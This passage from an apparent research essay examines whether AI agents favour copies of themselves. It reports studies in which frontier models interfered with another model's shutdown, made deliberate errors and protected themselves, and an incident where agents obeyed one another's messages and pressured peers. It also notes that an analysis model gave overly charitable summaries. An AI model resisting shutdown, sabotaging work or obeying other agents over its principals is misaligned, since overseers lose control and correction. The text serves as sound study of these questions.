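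Wijk and colleagues also suggest that agents may have taken one another's messages as instructions. Agents gave each other assignments, and some pressed others to keep their promises. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. If developers had rewarded teams jointly, agents could also have learned to give up their own scores for the group, and continued to do so in a test where they did not share a score. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

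Sacrifices made out of obedience should depend on whether someone asked for them, while sacrifices made out of concern for the group should depend on how much the group stood to gain. In the transcripts, some agents gave in to pressure, and others volunteered and gave explicitly altruistic reasons.

It is also unclear whom the agents were trying to help. They wrote of "peers" and "the collective", words that apply to any cooperating agent, and two different models were using the board. The copies also did not all behave alike, as one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

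Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. This is a particular problem for evidence of altruism, because an agent's flattering account of its motives could enter the analysis unchallenged.

### Protecting another model

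Experiments, unlike incident investigations, can control who benefits. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether a model would act to protect another model from being shut down. All eight models named in its abstract, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in at least some cases. They also acted to protect themselves. Some interfered with the shutdown or made deliberate errors in their work. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer. The model had an ordinary task and learned about its peer's situation from documents it read while doing it.

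The goal "that I keep running" gives an instance no reason to protect a different model, so something else must have influenced these choices. It could have been a general tendency to protect colleagues, which would lead a model to protect its copies even if it had no uncentred goal about them and didn't regard them as itself.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, makes this more likely. It retested five of the models and again found that they sometimes resisted a peer's shutdown, more so when they had worked well with that peer before. The researchers then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might lose their job. Across the models tested, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that the two effects are equal, but if the models had been protecting the AI as another instance of themselves, we would expect them to do less for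 a person.

Researchers could test identification with copies more directly by keeping the peer's history fixed and changing only whether the model is told that the peer is a copy of itself, a different company's model, or a person. In each condition, the model could give up one point of its own score to give the peer two, with no chance of repayment. A model that wants reward only for its own episode should refuse in all three conditions, and one that wants the highest total reward across all instances of its weights should accept only for the copy. If the model accepted in every condition, its concern would extend beyond its own instance but would not depend on shared weights.
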